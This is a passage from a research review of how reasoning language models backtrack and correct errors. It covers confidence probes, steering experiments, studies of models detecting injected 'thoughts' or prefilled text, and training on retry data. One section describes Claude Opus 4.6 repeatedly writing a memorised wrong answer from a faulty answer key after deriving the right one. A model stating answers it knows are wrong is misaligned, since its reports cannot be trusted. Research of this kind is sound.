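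The value axis and the confidence direction are the most likely to be versions of the same thing. Both affect a model's stated chances of success and how often it backtracks, even though one was derived from a game about paragraphs and the other from ratings of answers. The confidence direction was very similar across five test sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85 within each model, as expected if it represents a general assessment. Nobody has compared the two directions in the same model, which would be a simple test of whether they match.

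The commitment direction must be at least partly separate, since it controls backtracking while barely affecting confidence. It may act later, on the choice between continuing and stopping. Ward and colleagues' direction is harder to classify. It acts early and doesn't promote particular words, much like a general assessment, but it predicts much less accurately when a model will backtrack. Part of this difference may come from where the researchers measured activity. Cheng and colleagues measured it only at answer proposals, where the model has a clear choice to make, while Ward and colleagues measured it at every token.

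At those proposals, the position of a model's activity along the confidence direction correlated with the probability of a backtracking word, at between −0.46 and −0.68. In Olmo and Qwen, it also predicted whether the proposal would be the model's last, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence. R1-Distill showed no such correlation with whether a proposal was the last. Confidence may therefore influence the next word in all three models but have less effect on when R1-Distill stops.

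### Errors and low confidence

A wrong step can lower a model's confidence, but confidence can also fall when nothing is wrong or stay high after a mistake. Most of the evidence suggests that backtracking follows confidence in both cases, so a model may backtrack from a correct step or continue past a wrong one.

Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with altered versions, and the originals generally scored higher on the value axis. The clearest differences came from shuffling the lines and replacing variable names with single letters, rather than from real bugs. Renaming variables consistently doesn't stop a program from working, so the axis seems to respond partly to how orderly or familiar the code looks.

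Preference training can also raise the value for reasons unrelated to the task. The researchers trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". When asked to use that word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value. Models that had learned to avoid a word wrote longer code with more comments.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for a connection between confidence and reversals without steering the model. They trained a probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions, whether or not that answer was right. In 215 of 522 traces from a general knowledge test, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations together occurred 0.020 times per step in those traces and 0.045 times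 per step in the others.

They argue that such moments are therefore genuine when they do appear, but the data support a weaker conclusion. Reversals are more common when the model's eventual answer is less settled, but they still occurred at nearly half the usual rate in traces where the model was confident throughout. Those traces probably came from easier questions, which could account for some of the difference. A learned habit of checking would explain why reversals still occur when the answer is never in doubt.

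The timing of reversals relative to shifts in the probe's confidence is also inconsistent. On the knowledge test, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift as in periods without one, but this pattern disappeared on harder science questions. In GPT-OSS 120B, another reasoning model, the reversals tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed with the number of steps included in the window, so they don't establish whether a change of belief usually causes the written reversal or follows from it.

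Backtracking is hard to explain partly because models use the same word for different purposes. *Oops, Wait* (2026) classifies each use of "wait" by whether it comes before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, phrases such as "Wait, but actually" extend or reconsider the reasoning. After it, the model has usually reached its solution and is double-checking or summarising. A single threshold for low confidence can't easily explain both uses.

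Reasoning models may still have information about their errors. Probes can often tell right intermediate answers from wrong ones, and the evaluator in *Backtracking is Decorative* is supposed to assess correctness. But there is no evidence that this information triggers a reversal when confidence doesn't change. The best test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question in which the model had equal confidence.

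The closest available evidence comes from traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether a proposed answer was final, but the internal confidence direction still predicted it, with correlations of 0.36 in Olmo and 0.58 in Qwen. Both models therefore tended to stop at a wrong answer when this signal was high. Some traces ended with little confidence, when the model wrote that it had already spent a long time on the problem and would go with the answer it had.

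## Whether models monitor their internal state or read their own text

When a model writes "Wait, that's not right", it may be responding to internal activity that the text doesn't show, or to the text itself, which it reads much as it would read anyone else's. Researchers can't tell which from ordinary generation, because a transformer's activity depends only on its weights and the tokens so far, so the same text produces the same activity in the same model. To distinguish the two explanations, they have to either change the activity while keeping the text the same, or keep the text and remove whatever disturbed the activity.

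### Restarts during steering

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model, would recover after being pushed off topic. They asked it 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and added a vector for an unrelated concept at every token. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into many features, each ideally representing one concept. The researchers set each feature's strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model then looked for explicit restarts and scored each attempt.

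In one example, the question was how to calculate probability, and the steering vector represented body positions. Llama wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second still mentioned Snell's law, from optics, because the steering continued throughout.

Llama restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. Four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers. No model restarted in 7,892 unsteered answers, so the steering must have caused the restarts. The restarts don't depend on the autoencoder, since vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a success rate of 3.6%, although that figure is based on only about ten successes.

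These rates leave out answers that return to the topic without an explicit restart, so the smaller models may recover more often than they restart. The researchers tried a broader judge that looked for such answers, but dropped it because it scored too generously. Its top-scoring answers averaged 8.2 out of 10, while a human reader gave the same answers 3.3.

Llama also restarted less often than it could have. Prompting it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of answers with restarts to 31.7%. About half of those restarts improved the answer, the same share as without the added instruction. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama on examples of restarts also made it try to restart more often, without raising the success rate.

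### The same text without the steering

To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered, off-topic answers, placed each at the start of a new reply, and let the model continue without steering. If restarts depend on detecting the steering itself, they should disappear in this test.

| Condition | Answers | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
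| Unsteered, after 500 off-topic characters | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

Restarts became more common, so off-topic text is enough to trigger one. The model doesn't need to detect that anyone has altered its activity.

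The size of the increase is less certain than it appears in the table. The experiment needed long off-topic openings, which excluded the questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early, so the steered rate here is 2–3% rather than 7.4%. The unsteered model's restart rate was about equal to 7.4% or somewhat higher. The difference in success is larger and easier to explain, since steering keeps pulling the second attempt off topic too.

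The result also doesn't show that the steered model relied on the text alone. An internal signal could have contributed too, or steering could have made the model worse at reading the text, for instance by making the unrelated concept seem relevant.

### Staying on topic after a restart

A restart adds relevant text to the context, which makes further relevant text more likely. This could explain how Llama stays on topic while the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues tested the idea on 447 recoveries by scoring the relevance of steered text in three conditions. The text averaged 8.7 with no opening supplied. It averaged 30.4 after an on-topic opening written by the unsteered model and matched in length to the text after the restart. The text that actually followed the restarts averaged 54.5.

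The ready-made opening therefore produced 21.8 points of a 45.8-point improvement, or about half. The rest must have another cause, but that cause could still be in the text. An admission of error followed by a fresh start may be a stronger cue than ordinary relevant prose. The researchers also suggest that self-correction may engage other internal mechanisms, or that the model may use the disturbance as information about what to suppress.

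Selection may also have contributed. The paper defines a recovery as a case in which the last attempt beat the first, so the natural continuations came from answers that had already gone well, an advantage the ready-made openings lacked. The experiment shows that a generic on-topic opening doesn't reproduce the recovery, but it doesn't show that the model actively resists the steering.

### What the 26 features do

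Ablating the 26 features mentioned earlier lowered the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%. Ablating random features with similar activity gave a rate of 7.9%, so the reduction isn't a general result of damaging the network.

How the researchers found these features fits the view that the model reads its own text. They paired unsteered answers with either the right question or a wrong one and searched for features that responded differently to the two pairings. Because the search involved no steering, it selected features that respond to whether an answer matches its question.

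But the set doesn't respond only to off-topic text. About half of the features were no more active on mismatched pairs, and some of these were less active. Some automatic labels refer to hesitation or uncertainty, and others to document formatting or the acknowledgements in academic papers. On 20 new questions, ablating only the features that responded more to off-topic text reduced successful recoveries, as did ablating only the others. The paper reports these reductions as 30–45%, but its figures for the full set show a fall from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from about 12 recoveries to 9, with just under 240 answers in each condition.

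The timing of the activity is also hard to interpret. The features were 4.4 times as active before a restart as in answers that never needed one, and their activity began to change before the restart appeared. But the comparison answers had stayed on topic from the beginning, so the features could have been responding to the off-topic text without signalling a coming restart.

### Confidence readings in the text

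Steering is an artificial way to make a model go wrong. In Theron's tests, described earlier, the models made their own mistakes. After every step, they wrote one confidence percentage for that step and another for the whole solution so far, so they could record any doubt immediately.

The readings hardly changed at the first wrong step. Confidence in the solution so far fell by 10 points or more in 1.6% of cases for Qwen, 8.7% for Llama, 0.8% for Mistral and none for Phi-4. Only Llama's figure is notable, and its confidence also fell that much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. The readings distinguished sound reasoning from reasoning that had gone wrong with an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561 among steps at the same position in a solution. Step number alone, with later steps treated as more suspect, gave an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74 across all steps.

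The same models reacted strongly to readings that Theron wrote for them. The table shows how often their continuations contained backtracking words when the prompt included the instruction to re-examine work rated below 50%.

| Model | Wrong step, confidence set to 95% | Wrong step, set to 10% | Correct step, set to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.7% | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 92.3% | 91.7% |
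| Mistral 7B | 4.2% | 29.5% | 23.7% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 17.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |

When the confidence reading was set to 10%, the models backtracked almost as often after correct steps as after wrong ones, so their backtracking depended mostly on the number in the text rather than on whether the step was correct. Phi-4 normally wrote a confidence close to 100%. Lowering the reading even slightly, to 95%, after a wrong step raised its backtracking rate from 0.5% to 20.5% without the instruction to re-examine, but didn't help it recover.

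The 95% column complicates the conclusion that these models can't monitor themselves. At that stated confidence, Llama backtracked after 49.1% of wrong steps and Phi-4 after 17.0%, compared with at most 4.5% of correct steps. Both models must therefore have responded to something about the errors that their stated confidence didn't reflect. The count covers the whole continuation, so they may have noticed an error only later, when it led to an implausible result.

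Theron suggests three explanations for the flat readings. Writing a step may lead a model to treat it as true, the models may be unable to check such steps, or they may register doubt internally without reporting it as a percentage. He didn't ask the models to judge the same steps in a fresh prompt, nor did he compare their token probabilities, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. The earlier probe results from Gemma make the third plausible, although these smaller models may differ.

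### Disowning a word the model didn't choose

The clearest evidence that a model can consult its earlier internal state comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025). Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply, forcing it to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it, the models usually answered that it was an accident.

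A model could judge that it didn't intend a forced reply of "bread" by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by checking its activity just before the reply, which would have contained no plan to say "bread". To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the activity before the forced reply and left the text unchanged. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector later, while the model read the question about its intentions, had no similar effect.

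The verdict changed even though the text was the same, so it must depend partly on earlier internal activity. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure the vector hadn't overwritten what the model had read. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models.

This kind of check can expose a word that someone inserted or an unlikely token picked at random, but not a mistake that comes from the model's own false belief. For example, if a model was about to write that a discount is 30% and the text contains 50%, its earlier activity conflicts with the text. There is no conflict if the model wrote 50% because it wrongly believed that was the discount, so the check passes. The researchers also asked the model directly about its intentions, so the experiment doesn't show that the check runs unprompted.

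Other experiments test whether models can detect a disturbance before it affects the text. Lindsey told models that he might insert a "thought" into their activity and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if the model couldn't have inferred it from its own output. By that standard, a model that recognises an obsession after writing a few sentences about it is only reading its own text, and so far nothing shows that Llama does more than this when it restarts under steering.

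Evidence from other models is mixed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the detection result in large open models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that the ability emerges during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and depends on computation spread over many directions in the network. But *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026) reports a failure to replicate the result in a very large chat model and suggests that Anthropic's training may explain the difference. Because the ability varies so much between models, it is unlikely to explain most everyday backtracking.

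### Reversing course without recognising foreign text

If models often recognised inserted text as foreign, that could explain why they correct injected errors more readily than their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested for this recognition using harmless preferences, for which no answer is wrong. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 consistently chose independent games over blockbusters. The researchers gave it the start of a line of reasoning in favour of blockbusters. It continued the argument, then wrote "wait", said that some of its best moments had come from smaller games and returned to its usual choice.

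They recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference and separately asked it whether it thought any of its earlier text had been inserted. The table gives approximate shares for inserted reasoning that opposed Opus 4.5's preference.

| What Opus 4.5 did | Flagged the text as inserted | Didn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Moved away from the inserted position | 24% | 25% |
| Followed the inserted position | 11% | 40% |

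In about half of the reversals, the model did not recognise the inserted text as foreign. About a third of the insertions it did recognise still influenced its answer. It never flagged its own text as foreign.

Recognition and reversal also depend on different cues. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Claude models flagged it much more often but were hardly more likely to reverse. Reversal depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. This suggests that the model reacted to the text's content, and that style mattered mostly when someone asked where the text came from. In a separate test on conversations with replaced replies, models that only had to continue the conversation almost never remarked on the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

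Even when a model correctly recognizes whether it wrote a text, it can be relying on a trivial cue. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the replies. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the replies, and removing the tags changed how often it denied writing them.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes a signal that combines reading with internal monitoring. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens and high when it spreads that probability over many. Five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was absent in the base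 version of Llama 3.1 70B.

G. and Lindsey trace part of this to an internal measure of surprise, or how unlikely the model's previous prediction made the latest token. Changing that measure changes the entropy of what comes next. Surprise depends on both the text and the model's internal state, because it compares a token in the text with the model's earlier prediction. An injected error would often be surprising, while a mistake that the model considered the most likely continuation would not. This may help explain why injected errors are easier to correct, but G. and Lindsey measured uncertainty about the next token and didn't test whether surprise leads to a written reversal. They also found that when a model is asked whether its reply was prefilled, it uses a different mechanism, which becomes active only just before it answers.

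### Noticing a mistake without being able to fix it

Steered Llama often failed to improve after a restart because the cause of the error was still active. The same thing can happen without an experimenter, as in the well-known case of the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes ChatGPT answering a question about it with a long string of emojis, confirmations and denials.

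*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang. To write a token, a model has to build a vector in the residual stream that resembles the output vector for that token. For a seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". No token matches, so the output layer picks the nearest one, which might be a horse or a fish. On this account, nothing looks wrong internally until the token appears, so the model can discover the mismatch only by reading the emoji it has written.

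Each correction then fails for the same reason as the first attempt. The model tries again as if it had only picked the wrong emoji, but its mistake is the assumption that a seahorse emoji exists. A post by Theia Vogel, quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that this assumption may come from the many people who share it, or from the number of other sea animals that have emojis. According to heise online, Gemini and Meta AI answered the question correctly, but they also had information about a blog post explaining the problem, so their answers don't show that they would have escaped the loop without that information.

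In the seahorse case, the model has no correct token to write, but Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote the wrong answer even when it had worked out the right one. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" in the model's 2026 system card, which describes its testing and behaviour. In one training transcript, the model had to find the area of a triangle and reached the equation $-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$, which gives $S = 24$. It repeatedly derived 24 but kept writing 48, noting "I keep writing 48 by accident." It derived 24 once more, then gave 48 as its final answer.

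The cause was a wrong answer key in the training data. It listed 48 for this problem, so training had rewarded the model for that answer. Anthropic traced the 48 in the model's text to an internal feature that promotes that number and was already active while the model read the problem. The model seems to have memorised 48, and the memory competed with its calculation each time it stated an answer, even after it had noticed the conflict.

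At one point, the model announced that it was going to type 48 in its response before it did so. It may have had some access to the impulse, or it may have predicted the failure from the many earlier ones in its text. Anthropic found that a feature linked to admitting slips and another linked to panic were each active in many of these transcripts. The panic feature was also active in many long traces with no sign of distress, so its activity isn't specific to this conflict. Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems with wrong answer keys, but saw no distressed episodes of this kind in a pilot deployment.

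## Training on text that contains errors and corrections

Models learn little about self-correction from ordinary text, because writers usually delete their mistakes. Ye and colleagues tested whether they could make up for this by adding retry data, which contains wrong steps followed immediately by corrections.

Training a model on text that contains errors and corrections could teach it to make the errors as well as to correct them, because a model learns by raising the probability of each token in its training text. It also isn't obvious that seeing a wrong step followed by the right one would teach the model anything more than seeing the right step alone.

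### Correction markers in training sets

Chat training adds to the shortage of text containing errors and corrections. Tsui argues that the people who write and rate example answers prefer polished ones, and that synthetic answers are polished too because they ultimately derive from human examples. The table gives his full counts of correction markers per example for eight collections of training text.

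| Training data | 1st percentile | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat collections (each) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| s1K-1.1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts (reasoning) | 1 | 30 | 273 |
| OpenThoughts3 (reasoning) | 14 | 170 | 326 |

These counts exaggerate the difference in corrections between the chat data and the two large reasoning collections. "But" and "However", which Tsui also counted, have many other uses, and long traces contain more of any common word. One reasoning collection, s1K-1.1, also has few markers. Researchers have to train models on text with and without corrections to find out whether missing corrections cause models to leave errors alone.

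### Detecting errors after error-free training

Ye and colleagues used a program to generate math word problems so that they would know where every error in the text was. In each problem, some quantities depend on others, such as the number of backpacks in a school's film studio. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small (17 + 13 becomes 7), so the difficulty is in choosing what to compute next. The researchers trained models from scratch on these problems and tested them on longer ones.

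The most common mistake is to start a step too early. For example, a model might write "Define Central High's Film Studio as" before it has calculated the two quantities it needs to add. It can't erase those words, and it has no sound basis for the next number.

Even models trained only on correct solutions showed internal signs of the mistake of starting on a quantity before it could be computed. Ye and colleagues froze such a model and trained a probe that included a small update to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Just after a quantity's name appeared, the probe could tell with 99% accuracy whether that quantity was ready to compute.

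That figure covers all the quantities in a problem, including many that the model would never have got wrong. When the model did make mistakes, the probe detected the first one only about 60% of the time. In an earlier paper, Ye and colleagues had traced most such mistakes to internal states that wrongly marked a quantity as ready or necessary. The probe reads those same states, so it makes sense that it is least accurate where the model makes mistakes.

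The researchers then used the probe during generation, discarding each step it flagged and sampling a new one, up to 10 times per solution. The table compares this method with others, using models trained on problems that take at most 15 operations to solve and tested on problems that take 23. Beam search, in the second row, follows several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable.

| Method | Accuracy |
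|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 77.7% |
| Beam search with 32 candidates | 79.1% |
| Resampling when the probe flags an error | 80.1% |
| Resampling with a perfect detector, up to 10 times | 85.1% |
| Resampling with a perfect detector, up to 50 times | 87.0% |
| Pretraining on retry data | 93.6% |

Resampling with the probe gained only about two points. The probe missed many real mistakes, and a new sample from the same model may also be wrong. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from trying again at random. The evidence is weaker on another test, with 32 operations. There, a perfect detector with up to 50 retries did as well as training on retry data, at about 94%. But a perfect detector requires knowing the right solution, so it isn't a practical alternative.

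### Pretraining on retry data

To make retry data, Ye and colleagues added errors to correct solutions. At the start of each step, with probability $p$, they inserted the name of a quantity that wasn't yet ready to compute, followed by a special token meaning "go back". They repeated the draw at the same place, so the average number of errors per step is:

$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

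There is one error for every four steps when $p$ is 0.2, and one error per step when $p$ is 0.5. The special token doesn't delete anything, so the false start stays in the context, as it does in ordinary backtracking.

All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more errors in their data trained on fewer problems. The table shows their accuracy on the longest problems. The facts came before the question in some problems and after it in others. The last column is the average accuracy over all tests, including easier ones.

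| Error rate $p$ | 23 operations, facts first | 23 operations, question first | 32 operations, facts first | 32 operations, question first | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 91.8 |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 86.9 | 86.3 | 93.3 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 94.9 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 96.2 |
| 0.4 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 96.4 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 97.5 |

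Accuracy generally rose with the error rate in the training data, though not on every test. The gain came from problems that were longer than the training problems or otherwise different from them. On problems like those in training, even the model trained without retry data scored above 99%.

The models also didn't learn to make many errors. When $p$ is 0.2, each step in the training text has an 80% chance of starting correctly, so a model that favours probable tokens will usually start correctly too. Even when $p$ is 0.5, the most probable choice is usually still a right one, because the probability of an error is often split among more choices. If two quantities are ready to compute and eight are not, each right choice has a probability of 0.5/2, or 25%, while each wrong one has a probability of 0.5/8, or about 6%.

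At an error rate of 0.2, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. At 0.5, they went back two to four times per problem, compared with once per step in their training text. Masking, which leaves the wrong tokens out of the training objective, made the models go back less often but made little difference to accuracy. The solutions remained short, with almost no unnecessary quantities.

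Even with such low counts, correction could have produced the gain, since raising accuracy from 78% to 92% takes only about 0.14 successful corrections per problem. But retry data may also help a model avoid errors in the first place, because the "go back" token labels the preceding choice as wrong. The accuracy figures combine the two effects.

Real mathematics text rarely comes with labelled errors, so Ye and colleagues also tried fake ones. They took the name of a quantity from later in a correct solution and inserted it early, as a false start. With $p$ at 0.1, average accuracy was 95.5%, about as good as with real errors. With $p$ at 0.5, it fell to 74.6%, far below the 91.8% for error-free training. Sometimes the inserted quantity can already be computed at that point, and the model then learns to withdraw a correct step. This may be why frequent fake errors lowered accuracy so much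 when frequent real errors did not.

### Why light fine-tuning failed

Adding retry data to pretraining is expensive, and most developers start from a model that someone else has already pretrained. A common way to adapt such a model cheaply is LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

In LoRA, the rank of the weight update limits how much the model can change. Ye and colleagues used LoRA to train models on retry data with an error rate of 0.2, after the models had trained on error-free solutions. They tried many ranks and trained for about as many steps as in pretraining.

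| Training | All tests | 23 operations, facts first |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free data only | 91.8 | 77.7 |
| Error-free data, then LoRA at the lowest rank | 85.2 | 63.3 |
| Error-free data, then LoRA at the highest rank | 91.8 | 78.8 |
| Error-free data, then full fine-tuning | 96.9 | 88.3 |
| Retry data from the start | 96.2 | 91.6 |

Low-rank (LoRA) training made the model worse, and even the best setting reached only 92.9%. At the lowest rank, masking the errors raised the average from 85.2% to 90.5%, so most of the decline probably came from learning to make the errors.

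Ye and colleagues suggest that after a mistake, a model has to revise its internal computation to find a different next step, and that a small change to the weights can't add this ability. They didn't examine that computation directly. They recommend including retry data in pretraining and strongly discourage relying on fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning worked on the same models, so retry data can still help after error-free pretraining if all the weights can change. The main objection to full fine-tuning is the amount of training, since it used as many tokens as the original pretraining.

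### Self-correction during ordinary pretraining

The models in that experiment had never seen an error or a correction before fine-tuning. Real models pretrain on web text, which contains some corrections, though they are rare. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested whether those few corrections are enough for a model to develop some self-correction before any chat or reasoning training.

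The researchers used 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, which are copies of the open model saved at different points in pretraining. The checkpoints had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters. They gave each one a question and faulty reasoning, followed by "Wait,", and had it continue the text. The errors were planted in some tests and the model's own in others. The six sets of questions covered mathematics, code, logic and trivia.

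Signs of correction appeared early in pretraining. After 198 billion tokens, a 7B checkpoint continued one "Wait," with "we forgot the cow!" and a new answer. The model fixed at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set, and at least one of its own errors in 154. One success is a low bar, though, because many of the sets contained hundreds or thousands of questions.

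The trends over pretraining are more informative. The table shows how closely two measures rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Each range covers the six question sets.

| Measure | Planted errors | Model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the right answer | 0.70 to 0.84 | 0.09 to 0.69 |
| Explicitly acknowledging an error | 0.49 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.88 |

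With more pretraining, the checkpoints acknowledged both kinds of error more often, but they didn't become reliably better at fixing their own errors. Part of the reason is that, for each model size, the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint had answered wrongly, so the questions were especially hard. Some of the question sets were also small, with as few as 41 questions.

On grade-school problems with planted errors, the researchers compared "Wait," with no added text and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy after "Wait," closely matched a mixture of the other two conditions:

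$$a_{\text{Wait}} = e \cdot a_{\text{mistake}} + (1 - e) \cdot a_{\text{silent}}$$

Here $e$ is the share of continuations after "Wait," that explicitly acknowledge an error, $a_{\text{mistake}}$ is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and $a_{\text{silent}}$ is the rate of silent recovery with no added text. If these were 40%, 60% and 10%, accuracy after "Wait," would be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%, or 30%. "Wait," therefore seems to help when the model goes on to acknowledge an error, and pretraining makes that more likely.

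Without any added text, the checkpoints still recovered from errors more often as pretraining went on, but mostly without explicit reflection. Ordinary text therefore seems to teach models to continue a correction better than it teaches them to start one. The researchers were surprised to find so much explicit reflection in models trained on web text, and they did not identify which parts of that text produce it.

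### Fine-tuning chat models on corrections

If a chat model already has part of the skill, a small amount of fine-tuning might be enough to bring it out. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 5,306 short traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts. He compared it with the original chat model and with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training the same base model on about 600,000 traces. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

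| Model | Where the error was | Trivial questions | Grade-school problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | Own answer | 13.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| | User's message | 79.7 | 65.2 | 18.1 |
| After 5,306 traces | Own answer | 61.9 | 36.3 | 23.2 |
| | User's message | 67.8 | 55.6 | 29.5 |
| R1-Distill (600,000 traces) | Own answer | 46.2 | 59.9 | 48.9 |
| | User's message | 90.6 | 69.2 | 49.1 |

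The small dataset reduced the blind spot by 76.0% on average. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the blind spot also shrinks when the score on users' errors falls, as it did on two of the three tests. On grade-school problems, the blind spot fell from 97% to 35%. If the score on users' errors had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have fallen to 1 − 36.3/65.2, or 44%, which is still a large improvement.

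More than 98% of the 5,306 traces had nothing to do with mathematics, but the model improved on mathematics problems, so it is unlikely to have improved by learning new mathematics. Tsui's control suggests that the corrections in the traces account for much of the effect. However, the control data also contained some trial and error, since it included multiple-choice questions solved by ruling out wrong options.

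A model can learn a skill from such data but use it mainly in a particular format. When the errors were in its own answers, Qwen3 14B averaged 84.3% across the three tests with its reasoning mode on and 11.7% with it off. Both modes use the same weights, so the model must have the ability to correct these errors even when it doesn't use it.

Yang and Jia trained for retraction more directly. They took questions and answers like those in their retraction test and added "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer" after each answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,934 birthplace examples and 1,550 celebrity examples.

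| Questions | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 25.8% | 84.5% | 90.1% | 78.2% |
| Celebrity | 14.8% | 90.3% | 77.2% | 89.9% |

The model retracted far more of its wrong answers. About half of its answers to the birthplace questions were right, so the precision figures imply that the share of right answers it retracted on those questions also rose, from about 3% to about 24%.

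The training seems to have changed the model's judgement as well as its wording, since the original belief probe tracked the truth better afterwards. The original steering vectors still worked, so the same internal signal still controlled retraction. Steering towards "wrong" made the fine-tuned model retract every wrong answer, while steering towards "right" reduced recall on the birthplace questions to 28.5%. Yang and Jia tested the model only on the kinds of questions it had trained on, so the better judgement may not carry over to others.

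McKenzie and colleagues had less success. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write answers that go off topic, acknowledge the mistake and start again. In one example, an explanation of how to add fractions drifts into Roman aqueducts before returning to common denominators. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these examples with LoRA, masking the off-topic part so the model wouldn't learn to go off topic. Between 10% and 90% of the training examples contained a restart, and the rest were normal answers.

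The researchers then steered the model off topic. They adjusted the steering so that its first attempts were about equally bad after each kind of training. More restarts in the training data led the model to make more attempts but did not raise its success rate, even though the test used the same 38 questions as the training data.

### Why the results differ

The experiments started from models with different abilities. Tsui's chat model could already correct most of the grade-school errors when they came from a user, and Yang and Jia's could contradict its wrong answers when asked separately, so fine-tuning mainly had to get these models to use knowledge they already had. The models that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned had no earlier training on corrections, and they often failed to find a right step when they resampled a wrong one. It may be that LoRA can bring out an existing skill but can't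 build a new one.

The amount of training can't explain Ye and colleagues' result, because their LoRA runs lasted about as long as pretraining. It may matter more for how well a model corrects errors once it has begun to try. R1-Distill trained on more than 100 times as many traces as Tsui's model, but its blind spot shrank only slightly more, by an average of 84.1% across the 8B and 70B versions. The 8B version reached the right answer much more often on the grade-school and harder problems. But it also learned from its traces to reason at length, so corrections alone may not account for the difference.

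The kind of error also matters. When a wrong sum or name is inserted into the text, nothing forces the model to repeat it. By contrast, McKenzie and colleagues point out that the continued steering in their experiment could limit success however good the training is. Alternatively, the model may have learned only to imitate the wording of a restart. They suggest training the model while the steering is active, which might teach it to recover despite it.

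Ye and colleagues' models also differ from real chat models in size and in almost all of their training data, so the idea that light fine-tuning depends on an existing skill needs a more direct test. One option is to fine-tune early and late OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same few thousand traces. If the traces mainly bring out a skill learned in pretraining, the later checkpoints should improve much more than the earlier ones, even on problems that both can solve when the text contains no error.

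## What reinforcement learning adds

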